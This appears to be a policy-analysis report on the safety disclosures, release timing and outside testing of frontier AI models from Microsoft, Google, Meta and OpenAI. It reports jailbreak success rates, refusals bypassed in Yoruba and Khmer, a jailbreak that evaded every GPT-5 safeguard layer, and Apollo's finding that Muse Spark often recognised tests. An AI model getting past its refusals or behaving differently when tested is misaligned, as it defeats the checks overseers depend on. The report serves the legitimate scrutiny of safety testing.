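| Type of attack | MAI-Thinking-1 | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One simple change to the request | 4.4% | 7.0% | 3.0% | 5.7% |
| Several changes combined | 17.6% | 13.9% | 17.4% | 15.0% |
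| Attacks that adapt or take several turns | 26.8% | 32.3% | 25.1% | 26.4% |

MAI-Thinking-1 did about as well as competing models, whose results include the effect of their developers' own filters. But more than a quarter of the adaptive attacks worked.

Microsoft's red teamers also worked through more than 2,170 scenarios of 5 to 10 turns each. The success rate of attacks in the highest-priority categories fell by roughly 22 percent between the early versions and the final one. The *MAI-Thinking-1* report doesn't give the rates themselves, so readers can't tell whether the final rate was high or low. In separate tests, the AI Red Team and outside contractors found that the model answered requests in Yoruba, Khmer, Burmese and other languages that it reliably refused in English. Microsoft added training in the affected languages and says this closed much of the gap.

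Before release, each version of the model had to reach minimum scores on a set of safety tests. Microsoft sets these minimums based on how well its recent versions balance safety against usefulness, rather than using a fixed number. The standard therefore depends on what Microsoft can currently achieve, which may differ from what is safe enough. A second rule, that a new version must not do worse than the last accepted one, should stop the standard from slipping. Neither rule resembles a capability threshold, which depends on how much harm a model could do.

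### The missing dangerous-capability tests

The MAI-Thinking-1 report charts the model's responses to requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, one of the categories in which the model most clearly improved on Claude Sonnet 4.6. This content-safety result doesn't show how much the model could help someone who got past its refusals. The report addresses that question in one sentence, which says that structured tests of dangerous capabilities and uplift "are out of scope for this release."

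The sentence appears in the section on independent red teaming, so it may mean only that those testers didn't run such tests. Microsoft may have run them elsewhere, but the report includes no results. Microsoft's own safety framework covers both weapons and cyberattacks, so by that standard the omission is a gap, unless Microsoft judged the model too weak for the framework to apply.

If so, Microsoft would need to explain why. MAI-Thinking-1 scored 84.2 percent on GPQA Diamond, almost the same score as the largest Gemma 4 model. Meta published chemical and biological scores for the much smaller Muse Glimmer that August, but Microsoft published none for MAI-Thinking-1.

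Microsoft first released the model as a private preview for selected customers, which made the omission easier to defend. On 12 August, it opened the model to the public. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* (2026), which the company updated that day, mentions no further safety tests, though it warns against refusing legitimate requests "under the guise of safety".

There is a similar gap for agentic risks. Microsoft trained MAI-Thinking-1 extensively to write and run code, and the Transparency Report lists agentic risks among the model's key risks, along with harmful content and cyber misuse. But Microsoft's internal red teamers didn't test the model while it was using tools, and the safety sections of the technical report contain no results for agentic risks.

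### The cyber model's card

In July 2026, Microsoft released MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, a model for which hacking ability was the main concern. It finds and repairs software security flaws as part of MDASH, a larger Microsoft scanning system. The model's card, Microsoft AI's *MAI-Cyber-1-Flash* (2026), reports that using it for most of the work in MDASH raised the system's score on CyberGym, a test of finding real flaws, from 88.4 to 95.95 percent.

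By itself, the model scored 0.314 on CVEBench, which tests whether it can exploit real flaws in web applications. It scored zero on all three parts of ExploitGym, a test of writing working attacks. Some of the failures could be refusals rather than a lack of ability, because Microsoft tested the version it released, which it had trained not to carry out offensive tasks. The CVEBench result suggests that the model didn't refuse everything, since that test also involves attacks. Results from a version without refusal training would have shown whether the failures were refusals.

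The AI Red Team did much more work than the published scores cover. It tested the model on writing malware, finding flaws in critical infrastructure and building complete attacks, and it drew on more than a million jailbreak conversations. Microsoft AI describes this work but gives no results from it. It says only that an unnamed outside assessor had "no critical-severity findings", which leaves open whether the assessor found less severe problems.

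Microsoft also says it trained the model to forget material that could help with weapons, but publishes no test of whether this worked. Such a test would be useful, since OpenAI filtered biology from the gpt-oss training data with little apparent effect.

The limited reporting matters less here than it would for an open model because Microsoft restricts access to selected MDASH customers, reviews each one, and monitors how they use the model. Publishing some of the missing details might also help attackers. But Microsoft could still publish an overall success rate for the jailbreaks.

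### Disclosure levels

| Hazard | Phi-3 safety paper (open, 2024) | MAI-Thinking-1 report (closed, 2026) | MAI-Cyber-1-Flash card (closed, 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content safety | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Jailbreaks | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| False or unsupported statements | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cyberattacks | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Instructions hidden in outside content | 0 | 0 | 0 |

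These levels count refusal tests as content safety. The zero for weapons in the MAI-Thinking-1 column is a little harsh, because stating plainly that tests were out of scope is more useful than not mentioning them. The 1 for cyberattacks reflects outside testing of cyber misuse, but Microsoft gives no result for it.

The Phi-3 paper and the MAI-Thinking-1 report differ by only one level on one hazard, because Microsoft reported very little about severe risks for either model. OpenAI's two documents were also close, but that was because OpenAI reported severe risks in detail for both of its models.

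The Phi and MAI models are poorly matched for comparison because they are two years apart and differ greatly in capability. Both differences should have made the MAI report the more thorough one. Google and Meta published detailed results on weapons and hacking for their stronger closed models, but Microsoft did not, so keeping a model closed is evidently not enough to make a developer publish such results.

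### What Microsoft expects of its model cards

Microsoft AI's *MAI-thinking-1 model card* is short and much less informative than the model's technical report. It covers safety techniques in two sentences, one about the company's principles and one referring readers to the technical report. Six entries, including those for supported languages and the acceptable use policy, contain only the words "The provider has not supplied this information." The entry for output formats has the same notice, although the model outputs text. The entry for the training data summary also gives no information, but Microsoft AI's separate *MAI Thinking 1 Data Summary* now covers that subject.

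These entries come from a standard form. Microsoft says in its Transparency Report that it revised its templates for model cards and data summaries over the past year, partly to comply with a California law on training data and the transparency chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It says the documents should explain a model's capabilities, limitations and intended uses. Microsoft doesn't mention results of dangerous-capability tests when it describes the templates, so a team could apparently complete the form without publishing any.

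Microsoft describes its internal requirements as much stricter. Its Responsible AI Standard requires teams to identify, measure and reduce risks before release, and sets extra requirements for the most advanced models. Between July 2025 and June 2026, Microsoft reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features. The company does a good deal of safety work that outsiders can't see.

Microsoft's case study of its image generators is typical. Microsoft explains step by step how it tested the first model with and without filters. For the second, it says staff reviewed more than 2,000 images and found that "only a very small number" were potentially harmful. Microsoft must have counted those images, but it doesn't give the figure.

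### Models that customers can tune

Some MAI models are neither fully closed nor open. Microsoft AI's *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026) describes a service called Frontier Tuning, which lets customers customise MAI models. Customers could use such a service without receiving the weights. But Microsoft AI's *Don't rent a generic model. Tune your own* advertises "MAI Licensed Weights", initially for customers who work directly with a Microsoft unit called Frontier Company. The name suggests that these customers get a copy of the weights, though Microsoft doesn't explain the terms there.

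GitHub, Microsoft's site for software developers, added MAI Code 2 and the smaller MAI Code 2 Flash to its coding assistant on 17 November (GitHub, 2026). Companies including AT&T have already tuned Code 2 Flash. AT&T uses its version to analyse its 5G network, and Microsoft AI says this version beats OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at the task for a fiftieth of the cost.

Licensed weights would be safer than public ones in some respects. Microsoft can choose its customers and enforce a contract with them. Customers like AT&T also have little reason to build a weapon. However, if customers run copies on their own computers, Microsoft may lose much of the control it has over a closed model, and a thief could retrain a stolen copy. Customers who tune the model might also weaken its refusals without intending to or noticing.

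Microsoft's documents barely address how further tuning affects safety. The Phi-3 paper encourages developers to tune the models and add their own safeguards, but Haider and colleagues didn't measure what tuning does to the refusals they had built in. The page advertising licensed weights compares tuned models on cost and accuracy and doesn't mention safety.

Microsoft's practice with its own models suggests that a model needs new tests after tuning. MAI-Cyber-1-Flash is a tuned version of another Microsoft model, MAI-Code-1-Flash, and Microsoft gave it new safety training and a new red-team assessment. To make MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft combined three specialist models and then ran a final round of training, partly to improve safety. A customer's tuning would come after that round.

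Microsoft may review some customers' versions internally. It says that nearly 30 percent of the roughly 450 cases in its latest year of Sensitive Use reviews were custom products for customers. But these reviews are triggered by how people will use a system, for instance in decisions about healthcare, so tuning a model to analyse a phone network might not qualify. Microsoft could run its existing 9,500 jailbreak prompts on Code 2 Flash before and after a typical customer's tuning and publish both success rates.

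## How long after release the documents appeared

A safety document is most useful on the day a model comes out, when businesses are deciding whether to adopt it and outside researchers are choosing what to test. Developers sometimes publish the document later or not at all. Google took about three weeks to publish a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, its flagship in spring 2025, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card. More often, a short document comes out with the model and a longer one follows.

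The table counts days from when the public could first use or download each model, even if the developer called it a preview. The "first document" is the first thing the developer published about that model's safety, however short.

| Model | Public access began | First document | Fuller report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (closed) | 25 March 2025 | Model card: about 22 days | About 3 months |
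| Llama 4 (open) | Early April 2025 | Model card: 0 days | None with the release |
| GPT-4.1 (closed) | April 2025 | None | None |
| gpt-oss (open) | 5 August 2025 | Model card: 0 days | Retraining study: 0 days |
| GPT-5 (closed) | 7 August 2025 | System card: 0 days | Same document |
| Gemini 3 Pro (closed) | 18 November 2025 | Model card: 0 days | Framework report: 0 or 1 day |
| Gemma 4 (open) | 2 April 2026 | Model card: 0 days | Technical report: 90 to 120 days |
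| Muse Spark (closed) | 8 April 2026 | Blog post without scores: 0 days | Safety report: about 5 to 11 days |
| Muse Spark 1.1 (closed) | 9 July 2026 | Evaluation report: 0 days | Same document |
| Muse Glimmer (open) | 10 August 2026 | Model card: 0 days | Technical report: 71 days |
| MAI-Thinking-1 (closed) | 12 August 2026 | Technical report: June, before public access | Same document |
| Gemini 4 Argon (closed) | 13 October 2026 | Model card: 0 days | Safety report: 0 days |
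| Muse Spark Open (open) | 15 October 2026 | Model card: 0 days | Promised "soon" |

Some of these figures are estimates, because developers don't always date their documents to the day. Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, covered the new card on 17 April, so the lag was 23 days at most. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* is dated only July 2026. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) is dated 28 April. However, Williams (2026), in *Meta is back in the LLM game after a year-long break*, wrote on 20 April that Meta had released the 158-page report the week before, so Meta probably revised it after publication.

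Google DeepMind's index of model cards gives only the date of each card's latest update, so it doesn't show when a card first appeared. For Gemma 2, a 2024 model, the listed date is in February 2025. Willison (2026), in *Gemma 4*, quoted from the Gemma 4 card on the day the model was released, so the card was online by then.

### What thirteen releases can show

All five open models had some kind of safety document on the day of release, as did six of the eight closed models (counting MAI-Thinking-1, whose report was early). The difference could be due to chance. If the two releases without a document had been picked at random from these 13, both would be closed models 36 percent of the time. The sample also isn't random, since Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 are in the table partly because people complained about them.

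The open models' good record may also come from a practical need to tell people how to run a model they download. On Hugging Face, developers usually put these instructions in the model card, so the card would exist even if the developer had nothing to report about safety.

The order was reversed for the fuller reports in 2026, when those on closed models appeared sooner. Google and Meta took more than two months to publish full reports on the open models Gemma 4 and Muse Glimmer, while every closed model that year had one within about 11 days of release. Among Meta's summer releases, the report on the closed Muse Spark 1.1 came out with the model, while the report on Glimmer came out 71 days after release.

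The Muse Spark 1.1 document is a safety evaluation, but *Gemma 4 Technical Report* is a research paper with a short safety section, and the abstract of *Muse Glimmer 30B* (Abtahizadeh, Aghamelu and colleagues, 2026) is about how well the model works as an agent. A long wait for a research paper is weak evidence that a developer held back safety results.

The table gives somewhat better evidence of change at Google. Google took about three months to publish the fuller report for Gemini 2.5 Pro but no more than a day for Gemini 3 Pro, and it was prompt again for Gemini 4 Argon. The 2025 criticism or new legal duties may have led Google to publish faster, but the dates alone don't show which.

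### What people could do before the reports came out

A delay in documentation matters more when many people can already use the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro was nominally a preview during its three weeks without a model card, but anyone could use it, with some limits, through Google AI Studio and other Google products. According to Kahn and Nolan, Google was also making it widely available to US college students.

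Muse Spark's gap was shorter, and access to the model was narrower. SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts Muse Spark multimodal reasoning model* (2026) reported on launch day that Meta would bring the model to its assistant over the next few weeks, while outside developers had only a private preview. Meta published a safety post the same day, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). In it, Meta refers to the full report as if it were already public and says its tests found strong safeguards in every category. The post contains no scores, so readers had to wait about a week for the evidence behind Meta's conclusions.

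Google released Gemini 4 Argon in stages. Kavukcuoglu announced the model on 30 September 2026, and Kanchwala (2026), in *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders*, reported that a trusted group of security specialists would get it first. On 13 October, Kavukcuoglu opened it to developers, businesses and consumers. The model card and Dragan and Popa's post on safety are dated the same day, 13 days after the announcement. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives only the month. It is fairer to measure the delay from general access than from the announcement, because a small vetted group poses much less risk than the public, and Google could have cut off any of its members.

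The two open models whose reports were slow to appear were available to everyone from the start. Hugging Face supported Muse Glimmer in several popular software libraries on the day of release. NVIDIA's *Muse Glimmer* (2026) shows that the company also offered the model through its own service that day, with a link to a separate model card. People could therefore run and retrain Glimmer for 71 days with the chemical and biological scores on the card but without the technical report. If the report had revealed a problem, Meta could not have recalled their copies.

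Google's *Gemma 4*, the launch post, also directed readers to a card, but that card had no safety scores. Three months later, nor did the technical report. On safety, at least, readers of Gemma 4's documents lost almost nothing by the delay. (The delay was also shorter for one version. Willison listed four sizes of Gemma 4 at launch, and the report covers a fifth, with 12 billion weights.)

### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

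When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, it said the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins" but published no model card. On 2 April, a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model before release and that a card was "forthcoming". A week later there was still no card, and Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that Google had apparently broken promises it made on three occasions.

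At a White House meeting in July 2023, Google and other companies agreed to publish a report on every major public release more powerful than the existing state of the art. The reports were to cover tests for dangerous capabilities, important limitations, effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing. That October, Google accepted a G7 code of conduct under which companies publicly report what their systems can do and where people should not use them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, it promised to be open about its risk assessments and to explain outsiders' role in them, except for details that would increase risk or give away sensitive commercial information.

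None of the passages that Nolan and Kahn quote contains a deadline, so Google could argue that it kept its word by publishing the report late. This defence is weak because the White House pledge concerned public releases, and people already using the model needed the information most. Given what Google had said about the benchmarks, it could hardly have argued that the model was too weak for the pledge to apply.

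The card that appeared in mid-April was six pages long. Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, called the documentation "meager" and said it was part of a "race to the bottom" on safety and transparency. He was particularly concerned that it lacked important results, such as those from attempts to get bioweapon instructions from the model. He said Google might have released the model before it finished testing, or might have finished but decided to withhold the results until the model left preview.

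Google told Fortune it was "inaccurate" to suggest that it had gone back on its commitments. It said it would publish a more detailed technical report once per model family, when the final version became generally available. Bankston worried that specialised versions, such as those tuned for coding or cybersecurity, would then have no results of their own, even though tuning can change a model's behaviour considerably.

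A later version of the card helps in assessing both of Bankston's explanations. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), updated on 9 May, reports the results of severe-risk tests on the version released in March, which the public had by then been using for 45 days. The model solved 1 of 13 hard challenges in one hacking set and 2 of 5 stealth challenges, and averaged 0.73 on RE-Bench, where a human-written solution scores 1. Google judged it below every critical capability level, but it had reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks. In response, Google said it would test models more often and speed up its work on safeguards.

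Google also says in the card that its tests of Gemini 2.0 had made it confident that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a critical level. It argues that its alert thresholds are low enough for a model's results to also cover models developed before the next regular round of tests. Google's own rules may therefore have let it release Gemini 2.5 Pro before the new severe-risk tests were complete. The spokesperson's statement of 2 April is consistent with this. It mentioned "development" and "assurance" evaluations, and the card's results under those names concern content policy and the model's manner. The card reports the severe-risk tests in a separate section.

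If this is what happened, Bankston's first explanation was partly right, but Google was following its framework and had not necessarily cut corners. His second explanation remains possible, because Google could have finished the tests in March and published the results later. Either way, Google could have explained in a paragraph on the first day that it was relying on the Gemini 2.0 tests.

The May card is also relevant to Bankston's worry about later versions. When Google updated the model on 6 May, it repeated some of the hacking tests and published the scores within three days. It relied on the March results for the other severe risks. This was a reasonable compromise for a modest update, but it would be less convincing for a version trained specifically for hacking.

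The dispute resumed in August, when 60 UK lawmakers signed an open letter published by PauseAI, a campaign group. Nolan (2025) reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* that the lawmakers accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. They objected to the delay, the lack of detail in the first card, and Google's refusal to confirm whether government bodies had tested the model. Google replied that it stood by its testing and reporting and was meeting its public commitments, and that outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, had checked its models.

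Google had already published a longer report in late June. Google was still calling the model a preview on 9 May, so the report came at most about seven weeks after general release, though Nolan describes it as months after the full version came out. The report was not very late by Google's own standard, which ties the technical report to general availability, but it was about three months late by the critics' standard.

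The lawmakers addressed this disagreement by asking Google to define deployment as the point when the public can access a model, to commit to a set timeline for publishing safety evaluations, and to name the outside testers and the dates of their work. Google's handling of Argon would have satisfied the first demand, since it published the documentation when it opened the model to the public. It would not have satisfied the second, because publishing at release for one model does not commit a company to doing the same for the next.

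### GPT-4.1 and the "not a frontier model" argument

OpenAI said it would not publish a safety report for GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model". The same week, it published a full safety document for its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, which beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks.

The claim about capability was accurate. In its May card, Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with rival models, using scores their developers had published. GPT-4.1 scored 66.3 percent on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, while o3 scored 83.3 percent. On a test of repairing real software, GPT-4.1 scored 54.6 percent and o3 scored 69.1 percent. OpenAI's reason also fits the White House pledge, which covers only models more powerful than the state of the art.

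Kahn and Nolan instead compared GPT-4.1 with GPT-4o, an earlier model. OpenAI had promoted GPT-4.1 as the more capable of the two. Tests of GPT-4o had found some risks, all below the level at which OpenAI would hold a model back, and Kahn and Nolan pointed out that nobody outside OpenAI could know whether GPT-4.1 had crossed that level. The o3 results make it unlikely that it had, since OpenAI placed the stronger o3 below its High threshold. But those results are weak evidence of GPT-4.1's content safety or resistance to jailbreaks, which depend heavily on training. At most, OpenAI's argument justified leaving out the dangerous-capability tests.

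OpenAI didn't apply the same reasoning to its open models. gpt-oss-120b was also weaker than o3, but four months later OpenAI published a card of more than thirty pages for it and a separate study of its worst-case risks. In this case, the open model got far more documentation than a closed model that was also weaker than the company's best.

### Missing, late and empty documents

These cases call for different remedies, though critics in 2025 tended to group them together as broken promises. Even a short card would be an improvement when a developer publishes nothing, as with GPT-4.1 and Microsoft's MAI-Vision-1. A deadline would help with late documents, as with Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's Deep Research, a closed research agent whose system card came out weeks after the product in early 2025.

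A deadline doesn't ensure that a safety document covers severe risks. Llama 4 and Gemma 4 both show no delay in a table of publication lags, but Llama 4's card gave no results on severe risks and Gemma 4's didn't mention them. A more informative measure is the number of days until a developer published its first result from a dangerous-capability test.

| Days until the first severe-risk result | Models |
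|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | gpt-oss, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Muse Spark 1.1, Gemini 4 Argon, Muse Glimmer (chemical and biological only) |
| About 5 to 11 | Muse Spark |
| 45 at most | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| None in the documents above | GPT-4.1, Llama 4, Gemma 4, MAI-Thinking-1 |

By this count, Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than four other models, two of them open. Google's documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro, its closed flagship, was slow to appear and much criticised, but it eventually included hacking scores and a judgement against a threshold. The Gemma 4 documentation appeared promptly but never included either.

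### Why the protest was about closed flagships

The letter from UK lawmakers concerned only Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the late or missing documents in Fortune's coverage were all for closed products. One reason is that open models gave critics little to protest about in 2025, since Llama 4 and gpt-oss both had cards from the first day. The delayed reports on Gemma 4 and Muse Glimmer came a year later, so the letter and the 2025 articles can't show how critics would have reacted to them.

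The promises also drew attention to the strongest models. A campaigner can cite the White House pledge when a company releases a new flagship, but the pledge doesn't clearly apply to a 30-billion-parameter model that is weaker than several others already available, as most open models from these four companies have been.

Llama 4 was an exception because it was both open and Meta's flagship, and it drew criticism. Nolan and Kahn reported complaints that its safety documentation was short and lacked detail, and a week later Kahn and Nolan compared it with Google's six-page card. This suggests that critics cared more about whether a model was a flagship than whether it was closed. But they were objecting to the documentation's lack of content, so Llama 4 doesn't show how they would respond to late documentation.

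Muse Spark Open may provide that test. Meta introduced it as the most capable American open-weight model, so the old pledges arguably apply to it. Meta has promised a full evaluation report but has not given a date for it.

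## Who outside the company checked the models

Almost every result described so far comes from a company testing its own model. Outside reviewers give readers a reason to trust such results without trusting the company, but companies use phrases like "external testing" for several kinds of work.

In hands-on testing, outsiders give the model questions and tasks and report how it did. In a method review, they examine how the developer tested the model and suggest improvements, often without using the model. In a compliance audit, they check whether the developer followed its own safety framework, for example by running every required test before release. None of these can replace the others. A hands-on tester can find a model harmless without learning that its developer skipped half the required tests. An auditor could catch that but still not notice that the tests were badly designed.

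| Model | Outside reviewers | Kind of review | Before release? | Where the findings appear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (closed) | METR, SecureBio, Apollo Research, the UK and US government institutes, others | Hands-on | Yes | OpenAI's system card; METR also published a report |
| gpt-oss (open) | METR, SecureBio, Daniel Kang | Method review; hands-on for biology only | Yes | OpenAI's card and study; METR also published a summary |
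| Gemini 3 Pro (closed) | Specialist groups, unnamed in the framework report | Hands-on | Yes, on an earlier version | Google's report |
| Gemma 4 (open) | None named | None | No | None |
| Muse Spark (closed) | Apollo Research | Hands-on | Apparently | Meta's report |
| Muse Glimmer (open) | None in the model card | None | No | None |
| MAI-Thinking-1 (closed) | Outside contractors | Hands-on | Yes | Microsoft's report |
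| Phi-3 (open) | None in the safety paper | None | No | None |

Of the four open models, only gpt-oss came with an outside review, while outsiders did some hands-on testing of all four closed models. None of these reviewers or testers checked whether a company had followed its own framework.

### The review of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI asked the organisations METR and SecureBio and the academic Daniel Kang to examine its study of how dangerous a hostile user could make the model. Kang helped create the hacking test CVE-Bench. OpenAI gave all three an early draft, unpublished details of the training data and methods, and a one-hour question session with the researchers.

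According to the gpt-oss model card, the reviewers made 22 recommendations and OpenAI acted on 11. OpenAI adopted nine of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as highly urgent.

Some of the changes considerably improved the science. OpenAI added training data on finding faults in laboratory protocols, replaced an outdated virology test, and created a new test that models could not have seen during training. Wallace and colleagues built the new test by having scientists with doctorates write out protocols they had used in the laboratory that weren't available online. The final set had 52 protocols, and 12 experts answered one question about each to provide a human comparison. Among the biology tests, gpt-oss was most clearly ahead of the Chinese open models on this one. The review therefore led OpenAI to publish a result that was slightly awkward for its claim that the release added little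 to what was already available.

OpenAI explained why it declined the other three urgent recommendations. One was to stop using ProtocolQA, a test based on published protocols, to decide whether a model had reached the High threshold, because the test covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI replied that the test still gave it information it couldn't get elsewhere, and that it was too close to release to change its criteria. Another was to let the model make several attempts and pick the best one on every test. OpenAI expected little benefit, which fits the study's finding that this approach barely helped with hacking.

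The remaining recommendation matters most for the decision to release the weights. The reviewers wanted OpenAI's comparison with closed models to take into account that those models refuse many dangerous requests. OpenAI had compared the retrained gpt-oss with a version of o3 that never refuses, but the public could only use one that does refuse. If o3's refusals are hard to get around, gpt-oss would give an attacker more new help than the comparison suggests.

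Wallace and colleagues call the non-refusing o3 an upper limit on what an attacker could get by jailbreaking the model or by splitting a dangerous question into harmless-looking parts. In doing so, they partly concede the reviewers' point. OpenAI could have reported both comparisons. It gave no reasons for declining the eight less urgent recommendations.

METR published its own summary of the review, so readers don't have to rely on OpenAI's account of it. METR's involvement is good evidence that competent outsiders challenged the method, but it isn't an endorsement of the release, because METR did not assess that.

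SecureBio reviewed the method, helped with some of OpenAI's biology tests, and worked with OpenAI to run four of SecureBio's own tests on the retrained model. Few organisations have the necessary expertise, so some overlap between reviewers and testers is hard to avoid, but a reviewer who had no part in the testing would have been more independent. SecureBio finished its analysis before Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out, so it compared gpt-oss with only one of the three Chinese models in the study. The only evidence on how gpt-oss compares with the other two comes from OpenAI's own tests.

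The study reports no hands-on hacking tests by anyone outside OpenAI. OpenAI used public challenges for some of its own hacking tests, but its staff retrained the model, ran the tests and interpreted the failures.

### Hands-on testing of GPT-5

Outsiders did far more hands-on work on GPT-5, which OpenAI released two days later. In the system card, OpenAI reports more than 9,000 hours of work by over 400 external testers and experts. SecureBio tested the model's biology capabilities, Apollo Research looked for deception, and the security company Pattern Labs tested its hacking ability.

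METR estimated that GPT-5 would succeed half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours and 17 minutes. OpenAI let METR read the model's chain of thought, which ordinary customers can't see in full, and gave it other confidential information. METR disclosed in its report that, in return, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text before publication. There is no sign that OpenAI weakened METR's conclusions, but the report is less independent than one OpenAI could not block.

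The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tried to break GPT-5's safeguards against biological misuse. It found several jailbreaks that got past the model's refusals, including one that evaded every layer of protection. OpenAI said it was patching that one. This kind of testing would have been much less useful for gpt-oss, because users can retrain it to remove its refusals.

The method review was a sensible choice for gpt-oss, but having outsiders retrain the model as well would have been better. OpenAI's team used one family of training methods, and another laboratory might have found a more effective one. Anyone can now try this on the public weights, but the results would come too late to inform OpenAI's decision to release them.

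### Google's unnamed testers

In a letter in August 2025, UK lawmakers asked Google to name its outside testers and say when they did their work. Google told TIME magazine that one of them, the UK AI Security Institute, received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after its public release. The institute could still have found problems for Google to fix, but its work could not have informed the decision to release the model.

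Three months after the letter, Google DeepMind included outside findings throughout its framework report on Gemini 3 Pro but attributed them only to "third party evaluator(s)", so readers can't tell whether one group or several tested a given area. Google's earlier launch post for Gemini 3 mentioned early access for the UK institute and assessments by Apollo, Vaultis and Dreadnode, but readers still can't match these names to particular findings or judge whether each tester had the right expertise. Google doesn't explain why the report leaves out the names, though there may be good reasons for secrecy about people who test weapons knowledge.

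The chemical and biological testers worked through attack scenarios and found that Gemini 3 Pro could save time for people with technical training. For people with less training, it was of minimal use and sometimes made things worse, because its answers lacked detail. Other testing, on radiological and nuclear risks, put the model's potential for misuse at "moderate", the second-lowest of four levels. Google says that both results agreed with its own.

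Google gave the outside groups a similar, earlier version of the model. Google checked that the final version had not become materially more capable, and ran some limited extra weapons tests as a precaution. The outside groups chose their own methods, which makes their agreement with Google's results more meaningful. However, Google also concluded that their work "confirmed the effectiveness of the current approach" to assessing and reducing risk. This is Google's judgement of its own process, and it would carry more weight if the testers had reviewed the process and published the conclusion themselves.

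Google named only one outside organisation in its weapons section, Panoplia Laboratories, whose trial with novices did not test Gemini 3 Pro itself. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body co-founded by Google, coordinated and partly funded the trial. Google gave external testing its own sections in the later Gemini 4 Argon report.

Google names no outside tester in the Gemma 4 report. It could argue that an open model needs fewer invited testers because anyone can examine it after release. To some extent this has happened, since Meta published chemical and biological scores for Gemma 4 alongside those for its own model, Muse Glimmer. Google had no control over which tests Meta chose or whether it published the results, and invited testers rarely have that independence. But Meta wanted a comparison for its own product, so it had no reason to look for the worst Gemma 4 could do. Meta also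 published the scores four months after Google released the weights.

### Outside testing at Meta and Microsoft

Apollo Research, an outside tester, found that Muse Spark recognised tests more often than any model it had examined before. Apollo had tested models from several companies, so it could make a comparison that Meta could not easily make alone.

Meta doesn't report any outside testing in the Muse Glimmer card. Three of the six tests behind Glimmer's chemical and biological scores came from SecureBio, but Meta ran them. Using an outsider's test prevents a company from writing questions that suit its model, but the company can still run the test badly or stop after a good result. Glimmer learned by imitating a larger Muse model, so it would be worth checking whether it also recognises tests. Apollo could do this without Meta's permission.

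Microsoft's AI Red Team tested the Phi-3 models before release. The team was separate from the models' developers but still part of the company. It also tested GPT-5 as an outside tester, but it wasn't fully independent because Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI and sells products based on OpenAI's models.

Microsoft brought in outsiders to check its closed MAI models. It explains how contractors tested MAI-Thinking-1 in languages other than English, what weakness they found, and what Microsoft did about it. For MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, it only briefly mentions an unnamed assessor, which is less useful to readers.

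### Which models governments test

Governments can run tests that private groups can't, because they have classified knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks. In May 2026, Microsoft made testing agreements with the UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Google and Elon Musk's xAI also joined the US arrangement. According to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026), officials would get early access to the companies' most advanced models and assess them for cybersecurity, misuse and wider national security risks.

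That description fits Gemini and perhaps the larger MAI models, but not Gemma or Phi, since neither is its developer's most advanced line. A week after the agreements were announced, Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department's page about them had disappeared. The link first led to an error message and later to the center's general website.

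A June 2026 executive order then created a wider voluntary scheme in which developers would give the government early access to powerful models for cybersecurity tests. Officials showed companies the details on 4 August. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which relied on people briefed at the meetings, reported that the framework covered only closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and stated that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after their release.

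Under the scheme, the government would have 30 days to review a model before release. Meanwhile, the developer would limit its own employees' access, store the model in a high-security environment and keep detailed logs of who used it. These precautions make sense for a closed model, which the company will keep protecting after release. With an open model, the company is about to publish the weights anyway, so almost all the benefit would come from the testing. That testing would still be more valuable for an open model than for an equally capable closed one, because the review period is the last chance to keep the weights from being released.

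The exclusion soon looked temporary. The next day, Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026) in the Daily Signal reported that officials had told companies they were considering adding open models. On 13 August, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) cited a WIRED report that the White House was preparing to include open models once they reached frontier-level capabilities. 凤凰网's *消息称白宫态度转变拟扩大AI监管，开放模型也将被纳入* (2026), a Chinese account of the same report, adds that a White House official expected the change within months. The change would apply to open models as capable as Anthropic's Mythos-class models or OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

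Officials had commercial as well as security reasons to reconsider. If only closed models could get government approval, businesses might avoid open ones even when they were cheaper, and American companies might have less reason to develop them. PYMNTS wrote that the gap between open and closed models was already starting to matter to banks, payment firms and merchants choosing suppliers. But some officials admitted to WIRED that a 30-day wait could also slow development. The scheme remained voluntary largely because President Trump had insisted that formal regulation would help China catch up.

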